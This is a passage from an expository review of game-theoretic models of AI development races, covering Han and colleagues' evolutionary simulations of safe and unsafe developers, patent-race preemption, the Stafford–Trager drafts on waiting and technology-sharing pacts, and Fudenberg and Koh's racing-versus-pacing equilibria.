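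Conditionally Safe teams make no difference in a short race. Against an Always Unsafe rival, such a team falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so it never catches up and gets none of the prize. Its imitation threshold is therefore the same as an Always Safe team's. This kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games because one early loss matters little, but here the first round decides who wins. Detection also has little effect, because an unsafe team that is caught loses only one round's income.

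### Why a long race reverses the result

Han and colleagues also simulate a race of a million rounds with the same prize. The prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round in this race, so only the income along the way matters. Without detection, two Safe teams earn 1 point each per round and two Unsafe teams earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so all-Safe is jointly better when the risk *p* exceeds 50 percent. Speed no longer affects this threshold.

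If the only careful strategy is Always Safe, it spreads when 1 + 0.6 > (1 − *p*)(2.4 + 2), which means when *p* is above 64 percent. Between 50 and 64 percent, Unsafe still spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

Reciprocity can close this gap. In a race of a million rounds, an Unsafe team exploits a Conditionally Safe one only once. After that, the Conditionally Safe team matches it and earns 2 per round instead of 0.6, and it still earns 1 with careful partners. By Han and colleagues' formula, conditional safety spreads when 1 + 2 > (1 − *p*)(2 + 2), which means when the disaster risk *p* is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, it would spread even though the teams would earn more if they were all Unsafe. This reverses the dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to encourage risk-taking in a long race.

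The 25 percent figure depends on a questionable term in Han and colleagues' payoffs. A Conditionally Safe team that meets an Always Unsafe one plays Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the formula gives it no risk of a setback. If the formula includes the risk implied by the model's own rule, the condition becomes 1 + 2(1 − *p*) > 4(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Conditional safety then spreads exactly when it is better for the teams collectively. With no detection, the reversed dilemma disappears, and reciprocity serves the teams better than Han and colleagues suggest.

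The reversed dilemma persists when regulators detect unsafe work. If unsafe work has a 30 percent chance of exposure per round, Always Safe spreads when the disaster risk is above 34 percent, but the teams are jointly better off all playing safe only when it is above 45 percent. Between those levels, safety benefits the individual team, which gains the whole market each time its rival is caught, even though the group would do better by moving faster. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring raises average payoffs in this range.

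Whether a race counts as short or long in this model depends on the size of the prize relative to what teams earn each round. At a risk of 60 percent and with no detection, Conditionally Safe teams gain an advantage over Always Unsafe ones once the prize is worth less than about 3.5 points per round, which for a prize of 10,000 points means a race of more than about 2,900 rounds. With the corrected setback risk, the prize must be worth less than half a point per round, which means a race of more than 20,000 rounds. A race could therefore last for decades and still count as short if the teams expect the prize to be much larger than their earnings along the way.

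### Copying only some of the others

In the models described so far, any team can race and imitate any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the teams on networks, where each team races and copies only its neighbours. They leave out the conditional strategy and simulate populations of 100 to 1,024 teams.

On a square grid, the results barely differ from those without a network, whether each team has four neighbours or eight. Unsafe play in the dilemma zone becomes much rarer only on scale-free networks, where most teams have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. The reduction is largest when a team's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other.

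The payoffs in the table above suggest why. In these simulations, a team's success is the sum of what it earns from all its neighbours, so a hub easily outearns its neighbours and they copy it. An Unsafe hub with 50 Safe neighbours earns about 3,050 points per round, but only 1,540 once they copy it. A Safe hub earns more when its neighbours copy it, reaching 2,550.

This mechanism depends on teams imitating others based on total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of the network almost disappears. The result therefore fits an industry in which small companies copy the biggest company because of its size rather than compare profit margins.

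Cimpeanu and colleagues also test what happens if some teams play Safe whatever they earn. They convert teams to permanent safety one at a time, starting with the most connected teams, or hubs. In a short race in the dilemma zone, converting the hubs sharply reduces unsafe play in the whole population, and converting further teams adds little. In the innovation zone, the same intervention does less harm than might be expected, because most of the unconverted teams carry on as before. Giving the converted teams extra money or speed improves results only slightly.

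In a long race, a single permanently Safe team at the largest hub, one team in a thousand, is usually enough to make the entire population Safe, even where the teams would earn more by taking risks. In long races on scale-free networks, however, unsafe play sometimes persists at risk levels where safety would be better for all. A regulator who concentrates on the best-connected developers would therefore have great influence, but would need to know what kind of race it is.

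### Sanctions and rewards

Teams may also sanction each other directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy that always plays Safe and slows down any rival that played Unsafe in the previous round. A team might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. Sanctioning also slows the team that does it.

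Suppose that a sanction slows both teams by the same amount in a short race with *s* = 1.5. If each loses 0.75 steps per round, the imitation threshold for sanctioning teams drops from 78 to 67 percent. If each loses a full step, the sanctioning team stops, its rival continues at half a step per round, and the threshold is 60 percent. If each loses 1.5 steps or more, neither team ever finishes, and the threshold falls to 33 percent, the same as the joint threshold. A sanction can work even when it stops the team that imposes it, because that team would have lost the prize anyway. As Han and colleagues point out, this differs from ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the punished.

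Sanctions reduce unsafe development but do not eliminate it. When no team is Unsafe, there is nobody to sanction, so Always Safe teams do exactly as well as sanctioning teams and can replace them by chance. Unsafe then spreads again, and the cycle repeats.

Sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the team imposing them only a little cause a different problem when the risk is low. If a sanction slows the team that imposes it by 0.3 steps per round and its rival by a full step, the Safe team moves at 0.7 and the Unsafe one at 0.5, so the Safe team overtakes and wins. At a risk of 10 percent, Safe spreads through the population and every team earns 51 points per round, although each would earn 69 if all were Unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

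The loss is real only if the teams' payoffs are all that matters. In this example, an Unsafe team gains 18 points per round, or about 1,220 points over a race of about 67 rounds, and has a 10 percent chance of a setback. If each setback does more than about 12,200 points of harm to people outside the race, little more than the prize, society does better with the supposedly excessive sanctions. This estimate omits any benefit to outsiders of getting the technology sooner. Still, a finding of over-regulation has little bearing on technologies whose accidents mostly hurt bystanders.

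Rewards avoid the problem at low risk. Han and colleagues model a team that always plays Safe and gives a careful partner *g* extra steps per round, giving up *h* steps of its own. Its imitation threshold against Unsafe is 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*)/(3*s*). With *g* = 3 and *h* = 1.5, this is 44 percent. But rewarding teams are always rare, because Always Safe teams accept the rewards, give none and do better. Rewards still let a population return from Unsafe to Safe, because rewarding teams displace Unsafe ones and Always Safe teams then displace the rewarding ones. In the innovation zone, Unsafe teams then displace Always Safe ones, which is the outcome the teams prefer there.

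Sanctions reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards, except where giving a reward requires a large sacrifice and brings a far larger benefit. Han and colleagues therefore recommend sanctions for technologies that are clearly dangerous and rewards where nobody knows the risk yet. This advice is hard to follow in AI because the risk is most uncertain early on, when the technology is easiest to steer.

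### Voluntary commitments

A regulator doesn't need to estimate the risk if teams choose for themselves whether to commit to safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that can agree before a race to both play Safe. The agreement holds only if both sign. Only a team that signs and then plays Unsafe is sanctioned, so a team that openly refuses to sign can play Unsafe without penalty.

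The strategy that makes this work is to sign the agreement, play Safe with a partner that has also signed, punish it if it cheats, and play Unsafe against anyone who refuses to sign. Against a refuser, a committed team earns the same as any other Unsafe team, and the two split the prize. Two committed teams earn what two Safe teams earn. Apart from the cost of making the agreement, committed teams therefore do better than refusers exactly when two Safe teams earn more than two Unsafe ones. In a short race, this happens when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. The agreement thus lowers the imitation threshold to the joint threshold, which closes the dilemma zone even if no one has measured *p*.

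The simulations match this reasoning. At low risk, teams that refuse to sign and play Unsafe are the most common, so there is no over-regulation. At intermediate risk, the committed and punishing teams take over. At high risk, most teams play Safe without signing anything, because the risk alone makes Unsafe a poor choice.

Conditionally Safe teams also respond to Unsafe with Unsafe, but they gain nothing in a short race because they learn what their rival is like by losing the first round to it. When a rival refuses to sign, a team learns the same thing before the race starts and can match the rival without first losing a round.

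The weak point of these agreements is cheating, since a team can sign, play Unsafe and gain a lead over a partner that keeps its word. In Han and colleagues' model, some cheats survive when punishment sets the punisher back as much as the cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheats, and weaker institutional sanctions leave more unsafe play in the dilemma zone. Both versions require someone to notice a breach within one round and be able to slow the offender down. The model covers agreements between two teams, and Han and colleagues leave agreements among several for later work.

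More recent models include people who aren't racing. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users, who decide whether to trust an AI system, and regulators, who may or may not do their job. In this model, some trustworthy development appears if governments reward regulators for good work and the system is not too risky for its users. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers and finds that the outcome depends mainly on how expensive it is to check on developers. When checking is expensive, companies can shift growing risks onto their users. According to a review of the field, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), it is still an open question when profit-sharing schemes such as the windfall clause would reduce competitive pressure.

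### From a hundred imitators to a handful of developers

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a summary of this work, describes the population as 100 development teams. Only a few companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and the size of the population affects the thresholds. For a short race between pairs drawn from a population of *Z* teams, the imitation formula gives a threshold of

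1 − (*Z* − 2)/(*s*(3*Z* − 2)).

With *s* = 1.5, this is 78 percent for 100 teams, 85 percent for five and 90 percent for three. With two teams, Safe never has the advantage. The reason is that imitators care about relative success. In a small population, an Unsafe team that takes the prize from a Safe rival noticeably lowers the average against which others judge it, and a Safe team has few other Safe teams to meet. So if a handful of developers really did imitate one another, the dilemma zone would be wider than the published figures suggest. (Races in which more than two teams compete at once widen it too, for other reasons.)

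It is less clear that developers would imitate in the way the model requires. Teams in the model compare average payoffs, which already include the chance of a setback. A developer would have to watch many races to know these averages. Suppose it sees the result of only one. At a risk of 60 percent, an Unsafe team that has raced a Safe one has a 40 percent chance of a very large payoff and otherwise loses everything. A Safe team then copies it about 40 percent of the time, instead of the 74 percent when teams compare averages, while the Unsafe team switches to Safe about 60 percent of the time. When most teams are Safe, imitation would therefore tend to reduce the number of Unsafe teams, although Unsafe takes over at this risk in the published model. Unsafe would still persist once it was common, because a lone Safe team earns almost nothing.

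Developers can also think ahead, which imitators in these models don't do. A company with four known rivals may hold back from cutting corners because it expects them to respond. Han also notes that players switch strategies only at the end of a generation, so a team that finds the technology more dangerous than it expected can't change course until the race is over. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that AGI may require the results of several races of different lengths, while their model treats it as the prize of a single race.

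The list of strategies is the most fragile part of the model, because imitation can spread only what some team already does, and the modeller decides in advance what teams may do. At a risk of 90 percent, well inside the compliance zone, an Always Safe population looks secure against Always Unsafe newcomers, but a team can beat an Always Safe rival by playing Unsafe in a single round, as in the volunteers' race. In a race of 100 rounds, that one round carries a setback risk of only 0.9 percent, and the team earns about 100 points per round instead of 51. A Conditionally Safe rival would respond with one Unsafe round of its own and draw level, so reciprocity, which seemed useless in a short race, matters once teams can make small departures from safe play. Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies its rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that this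 strategy becomes the most common in their model at a maximum risk of 60 percent.

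## Leaders, laggards and the choice to wait

A team that can see its rival's progress may change strategy depending on whether it is ahead or behind. Economists first studied this in patent races, where the first firm to finish takes the prize and the loser's research spending is wasted. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) worked out when two firms keep competing and when one gives up.

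### How a small lead can end a race

In Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and neither firm can speed up its research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two would both lose money if they stayed to the end. As a result, a firm that starts even slightly earlier faces no competition. If both stayed in, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. It would never quit after that, so the laggard would have to drop out. The laggard can foresee this at the start, so it never enters, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small head start.

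Preemption is weaker if the laggard can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when research has two stages and the laggard, by luck, finishes the first stage before the leader. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a laggard can then catch up before the leader reacts.

A small example of a race with a delay shows why a laggard might still give up. Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth 20 points. In each round, a firm can stay where it is and lose no points, advance one step and lose 1 point, or advance two steps and lose 3. Both firms choose at the same time. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and chance settles an exact tie.

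The leader is two steps from the finish and the laggard is four. The laggard gives up at the start and the leader finishes at one step per round, because the leader would probably speed up if the laggard tried to catch up. If the leader took one step per round whatever happened, the laggard could take two, tie for the prize and expect 10 − 6 = 4 points. But after one fast round, the laggard has used 3 points and is still a step behind, with the leader one step from the finish. In equilibrium, the leader then takes two steps 70 percent of the time, which guarantees that it wins. A laggard that tries to draw level therefore gets its half share of the prize only 30 percent of the time. That is worth 3 points on average, the same number it uses in the attempt. The laggard would therefore have used 3 points in the first round to reach a position worth nothing.

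A larger prize doesn't bring a firm that is two steps behind back into the race. But firms that are level race hard. If each has six steps to go, each takes two steps per round and expects 1 point, although each would expect 4 if both took one step per round.

Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), presents a race, developed with Christopher Harris, in which two firms take turns choosing how far to advance. Which firm is ahead depends not only on their distances from the finish but also on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. For example, suppose progress rises with the square root of spending, the firms are equally patient and turns follow each other quickly. A firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can then be up to twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

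Chance makes these results less extreme. In other models in the thesis, forerunners of a 1987 paper by Harris and Vickers, firms work hardest when they are close together. In one of these models, both firms work much less once one takes the lead, but neither stops completely.

In these patent race models, rushing can waste money but cannot cause a disaster, and the leader can slow down once a laggard gives up. If AI races worked the same way, a wide lead would be the safest situation, as it is in the static model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions.

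### Waiting until the technology is understood

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary November 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds a shared disaster and makes waiting valuable. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. Each period, a state either deploys the technology or waits, and then has a fixed chance of rising one level. Learning costs nothing. At level 3, the technology is safe and sure to work.

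Below level 2, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the AI it knows how to build. At level 2, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and each state loses 1 if there is a disaster.

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other, the laggard, is at level 1. With values in the range the draft illustrates, each time the laggard deploys the only version it has, there is a 3 percent chance that it wins, an 11 percent chance that it causes a disaster and an 86 percent chance that nothing happens. A state at level 2 could deploy an equally powerful version with a 13 percent chance of winning and only a 1 percent chance of disaster. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more.

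The model's formulas then give these chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with a laggard | Risk if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| **0.5** | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| **0.9** | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits has an expected loss of about 0.88, because the leader will almost certainly win. A disaster would be only 0.12 worse than that, while winning would be 0.88 better, so the laggard gains by deploying a version that is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.52, so a disaster would be much worse.

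Catching up makes the laggard more careful for two reasons. It can deploy an equally powerful version at much lower risk, and it has an even chance of winning if both states wait. Two tied states that wait for level 3 each expect a loss of *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. One of them gains by deploying the weaker version early only if *e*/2, multiplied by the chance that early deployment ends the race, exceeds the chance of disaster. In this example early deployment ends the race 14 percent of the time, so tied states both wait when enmity is below about 0.14.

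A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, but only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working. A laggard with little chance of success waits even when enmity is high. If its technology improves enough to give it a chance, the danger first rises, then falls as the race becomes close.

The leader may also deploy early, both to win and to end the race before the laggard deploys a more dangerous system that could cause a disaster. The second motive disappears in a version of the model where a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, but the draft's main results still hold.

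### When a safer technology raises the risk

In the same model, making the most powerful version safer can increase the total danger. The draft illustrates this with an enmity of 0.3 and a weaker version that carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The race again starts with a leader and a laggard, but learning is faster, with a 25 percent chance per period. The overall risks below follow from the model's formulas:

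| Risk of a state's most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard reaches level 2 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | Waits | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| **18%** | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| **15%** | Deploys the most powerful version | Deploys its only version | Deploy the most powerful version | 16% |

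Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent roughly quadruples the overall risk, because both states stop waiting. Even a cut to just above 5 percent would leave the overall risk higher than at the start. Economists call this change in behavior risk compensation. It is strongest where the states were being careful, so safety research is more likely to backfire when enmity is low. Lower enmity itself never raises the risk in this model.

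Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they say the major powers had not deployed for fear of mistakes. Partial improvements in safety might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while they were still quite dangerous. They suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

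This advice needs caution because the model has only three levels of knowledge and a few versions to choose from. States therefore switch abruptly from waiting to deploying, which causes the sudden jumps in the table. Where there are several equilibria, the draft reports the least dangerous, so its figures depend on states coordinating on that one. Stafford and colleagues prefer policies that reduce enmity to those that help either side change the gap, although their results imply that outsiders could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead.

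### Trading technology for restraint

States in *Safety Not Guaranteed* respond only to current knowledge levels, so they can't reward or punish past behaviour. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, they can. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

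In this model, two states pay for research that produces a series of discoveries. Each brings some immediate benefit, and any of them might be transformative AI (TAI), which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing after reaching TAI. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the pact ends permanently and the states go back to acting without an agreement, which usually means a race.

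No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because each side would lose its benefits by breaking it. Under the pact, the leader is certain to reach TAI first and avoids accidents caused by the laggard's research. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology for free.

Paying the laggard to stay out is simpler but can fail, because the gap keeps growing while the laggard does no research. Suppose a laggard five discoveries behind would give up even without payment. The leader would then stop paying at a gap of five. At a gap of four, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this, so it has no reason to pay at four either. The same reasoning applies at three, and so on back to the start. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

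Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race. Payments can still work when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect to collect them for a long time before the gap grows. Stafford and Trager find cases where only payments work, cases where only sharing works, and cases where both do.

### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

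Whether a pact is possible depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind won't do research, with or without a pact. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. It resembles the discouragement of laggards in patent races.

If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research even when it has almost no chance of reaching TAI. The leader may then be willing to share only while the laggard is a serious rival, and the laggard may be willing to stop only if it isn't too close to winning. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

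In the numerical example, a state loses 1 point per period while it does research, which produces a discovery 40 percent of the time. A discovery earns 0.9 points per period for a state that has it alone, or 0.45 each if both have it. The winner gains 1 point per period from TAI, and the loser loses 4. Each state's research also causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 points per period.

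A pact works here only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of reaching TAI first to give up its research. At a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to break the pact. By keeping one discovery to itself, the leader permanently gains an extra 0.45 points per period. But it also suffers the accidents caused by the laggard's research and risks losing the race to TAI, which would leave it 5 points per period worse off than winning. Once the laggard is three discoveries behind, that risk is too small to deter the leader from breaking the pact.

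Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach. If the team that loses the race to TAI loses only 1 point per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, though, no pact is possible at any gap.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. They added guarantees about civilian technology after other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries could now develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

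The treaty is suggestive evidence for the model rather than a test of it. Security guarantees from the superpowers also gave states a reason not to build nuclear weapons, and some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to pursue them. One historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the treaty traded technology for restraint. The nuclear powers also already had the weapon when they made the offer, but a laggard in an AI pact would have to let its rival reach TAI first, which is an important difference.

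Uncertainty about when TAI will arrive also helps sustain the pact. Every discovery has the same chance of being TAI, so neither state ever knows that TAI is close. A laggard that did know would expect to receive less shared technology and might start racing while it still had a chance of winning.

### Give up, gamble or bargain

These models make three different predictions about what a laggard will do:

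| Prediction | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| **Gives up** | Staying in the race costs money, only the final prize pays, and the leader can respond in time |
| **Gambles** | Waiting is free, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and an immature technology might still win |
| **Bargains** | Both states can respond to past behaviour, and the laggard is close enough to be a threat but not close enough to prefer racing |

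The predictions are compatible because each model leaves out something that another depends on. The patent-race models include no risk of disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, nobody can save money by leaving the race or make a deal that depends on past conduct. In *The IAEA Solution*, states choose whether to do research but not how carefully to do it, so a laggard can't win by cutting corners. None of these models lets a laggard choose among leaving the race, making a deal and cutting corners.

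For AI companies, income from existing products makes the first prediction less likely to hold. A firm that falls behind in a patent race can expect only further costs, while a company with the second-best AI model may still earn enough from it to pay for more research. Stafford and Trager's model represents this income as the value of ordinary discoveries, which can keep a laggard in the race even when it has almost no chance of reaching TAI.

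A laggard that stays in the race has a reason to gamble if it can release a powerful system before understanding it. Its choice then depends more on how bad it thinks losing would be than on the size of the gap alone. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, volunteers who fell behind tended to play Unsafe, although their setbacks were private. A leader that fears such a gamble can offer the laggard a deal or, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow down and let it catch up.

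## Racing or pacing when firms can change speed at any time

A leading firm may slow down for a rival without getting anything in return if it expects neither will race once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would behave this way. In their model, the firms can change speed at any moment, see each other's capability immediately and lose all future profits in a disaster.

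### Profits and the effective hazard

The leading capability is safe as long as it doesn't exceed a threshold that rises at a constant rate *g*. Two firms that race from the threshold move away from it at speed 1 − *g*, and two firms that pace stay on it. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profits at the rate

e<sup>α*A*<sub>own</sub> − β*A*<sub>rival</sub></sup>,

where *A* is capability, α is the gain from the firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress makes both firms richer. Development has no direct cost. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which has to exceed α − β, because otherwise the profits of two racing firms could add up to an infinite amount.

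In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is a decade, a racing firm raises its own profits at 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent a year, and both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year.

Above the threshold, the hazard rate may be constant or may rise with distance, so a race can pass through many different levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh reduce them to one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as the real, changing one. If *R* is the value of joint racing from the threshold, per unit of starting profit, then

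λ<sup>eff</sup> = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β).

The effective hazard is also a weighted average of the hazard rates along the race, with the most weight on the stages that contribute most to expected, discounted profits. With heavy discounting, those are the early stages. A constant hazard of 0.9 gives a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. A hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily can have the same effective value but give an 80 percent chance of disaster within that time.

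### Three regions of risk

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without any danger, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.400 in the example. This value is a multiple of current profits per unit of time, so with time measured in decades, it equals four years of current profits. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard reduces their value just as a higher discount rate would. With a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm is worth 1/(3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

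Slowing from full speed to *g* is worthwhile for a firm if the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it loses. The lost growth sets two cutoffs, depending on whether the rival also slows down. If both firms slow down, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress hurts it less. If only one slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

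| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

On the decade scale, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. In the lowest region, pacing fails because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, and that value exceeds the value of pacing. The example, at 0.9, is in the middle region, so racing and pacing are both equilibria, even though pacing is worth 16 percent more to each firm.

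In the table, "only" compares just two strategies, racing from every position and a pacing strategy that responds to the current gap and danger. Firms that also take past behavior into account may have other equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh prove that level firms on the threshold always race at low risk, whatever strategies they use, if *r* + λ<sup>eff</sup> is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). That limit is 5 in the example, so the proof would cover a discount rate of 5 but not 3. With less discounting, the firms might gain from an arrangement in which one of them builds a lead.

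### The same race with a single choice

The value of being able to respond becomes clear if two level firms must choose once between racing forever and pacing forever. With a hazard of 0.9, the profit formula gives these values:

| Own value, rival's value | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace forever** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **Race forever** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

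This is a prisoner's dilemma. The single-choice game remains one throughout the middle region, where firms that can adjust their speed have a pacing equilibrium.

The firms' preferences are the same in both versions. But a firm can earn 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing while the firm races ahead, and a rival that can change speed will start racing immediately. The first firm would then have no lead, and would earn only 0.345 if it kept racing. Racing briefly and then returning to pacing would also earn it less than pacing throughout.

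### Why slowing down alone fails

In the racing equilibrium, each firm expects the other to race whatever happens. If two firms are equally capable and one slows to the speed of safety, the other moves ahead. The slower firm gives up growth without reducing the danger, which depends only on the leader's capability, so its value falls from 0.345 to 0.256.

A firm that is already ahead can at least reduce the danger for a while by pacing, but whether it benefits depends on what its rival does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces, a racing laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the decade scale. If the laggard then keeps racing, the leader has gained two safe years but lost its lead. This outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start. If the laggard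 instead starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader's initial slowdown is worth about 0.370, which is better than racing.

At this level of risk, a firm would still race even if its rival stopped permanently. It would value racing at 0.526 and pacing at 0.500, because it gains more from its own growth than it loses from the danger. A firm on its own prefers to pace only when the risk is above the upper cutoff.

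According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about unilateral restraint. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would instead have to promise to pace for as long as its rival does. If it promised to pace unconditionally, its rival would get the 0.417 in the table.

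To move from racing to pacing, both firms have to change their expectations together. Public calls for pacing might help them do so. They don't need a binding contract, since neither would gain by leaving the pacing equilibrium. Doing without one may matter in practice, because a formal deal between competitors to slow down raises problems under American antitrust law, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

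### When the leader waits

In the pacing strategy, the laggard always races at full speed until it draws level with the leader. This adds no danger, because the laggard's capability is below the leader's. It also shortens the leader's wait, and if the wait were longer, the leader might prefer to race on. Both firms are therefore following the pacing equilibrium when one stands still and the other races to catch up, although an outsider might think that cooperation had broken down.

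The leader's choice depends on its lead and on how far it has passed the threshold. It races while its capability is below the threshold, since there is no danger yet. At the threshold, in the example, it paces and waits for the laggard if its lead is no more than about 0.29, a distance that a racing laggard would take almost three years to cover on the decade scale. With a larger lead, it races forever, because the laggard would need six years or more to draw level with a pacing leader. The leader's profit advantage would shrink all that time, and the safe future with two level firms would be too far away to make up for the loss.

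So a large lead can be dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because progress is profitable in itself and a leader may race even if nobody can catch it. But if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead is. In the static model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a large lead makes the leader more careful.

If a leader already above the threshold decides to wait, it stops completely and stays exposed to the danger until safety catches up. In the example, if safety takes seven months to catch up, the leader stops only if its lead is less than about ten months of the laggard's racing.

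Even firms that are level with each other give up on safety if it has fallen too far behind. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms pause if they are no more than 0.062 above the threshold, and beyond that they race forever. On the decade scale, they will wait up to about 15 months for safety to catch up. If they raced together from the threshold for longer than that, perhaps because of a misunderstanding, they would not return to pacing, although they would have if they had noticed the problem a few months earlier.

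The leader's third option is to race further and then stop. Racing first adds to its capability and keeps its full lead for longer, but increases the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the safety threshold advances at a rate of 0.9, and the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above it. The leader starts above the threshold, races briefly and stops. The laggard catches up with the leader before the threshold does, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them, and then they pace together. Delaying the stop makes sense only if the hazard rises with distance. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, waiting is most valuable when it starts immediately, so the leader either stops at once or never stops.

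### Faster safety, higher risk and patience

Faster safety progress favors pacing. If the hazard stays at 0.9 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not when safety advances at a rate below 0.1. Both are equilibria between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is above 0.55.

That result depends on the hazard jumping to its full level as soon as the firms pass the threshold. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, faster safety reduces the extra growth that firms get by racing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, so faster safety never makes pacing harder to sustain. With the example's other values, however, the racing equilibrium remains at any safety speed below 1 if the hazard rises by less than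 4 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 2, there is no pacing equilibrium at any safety speed.

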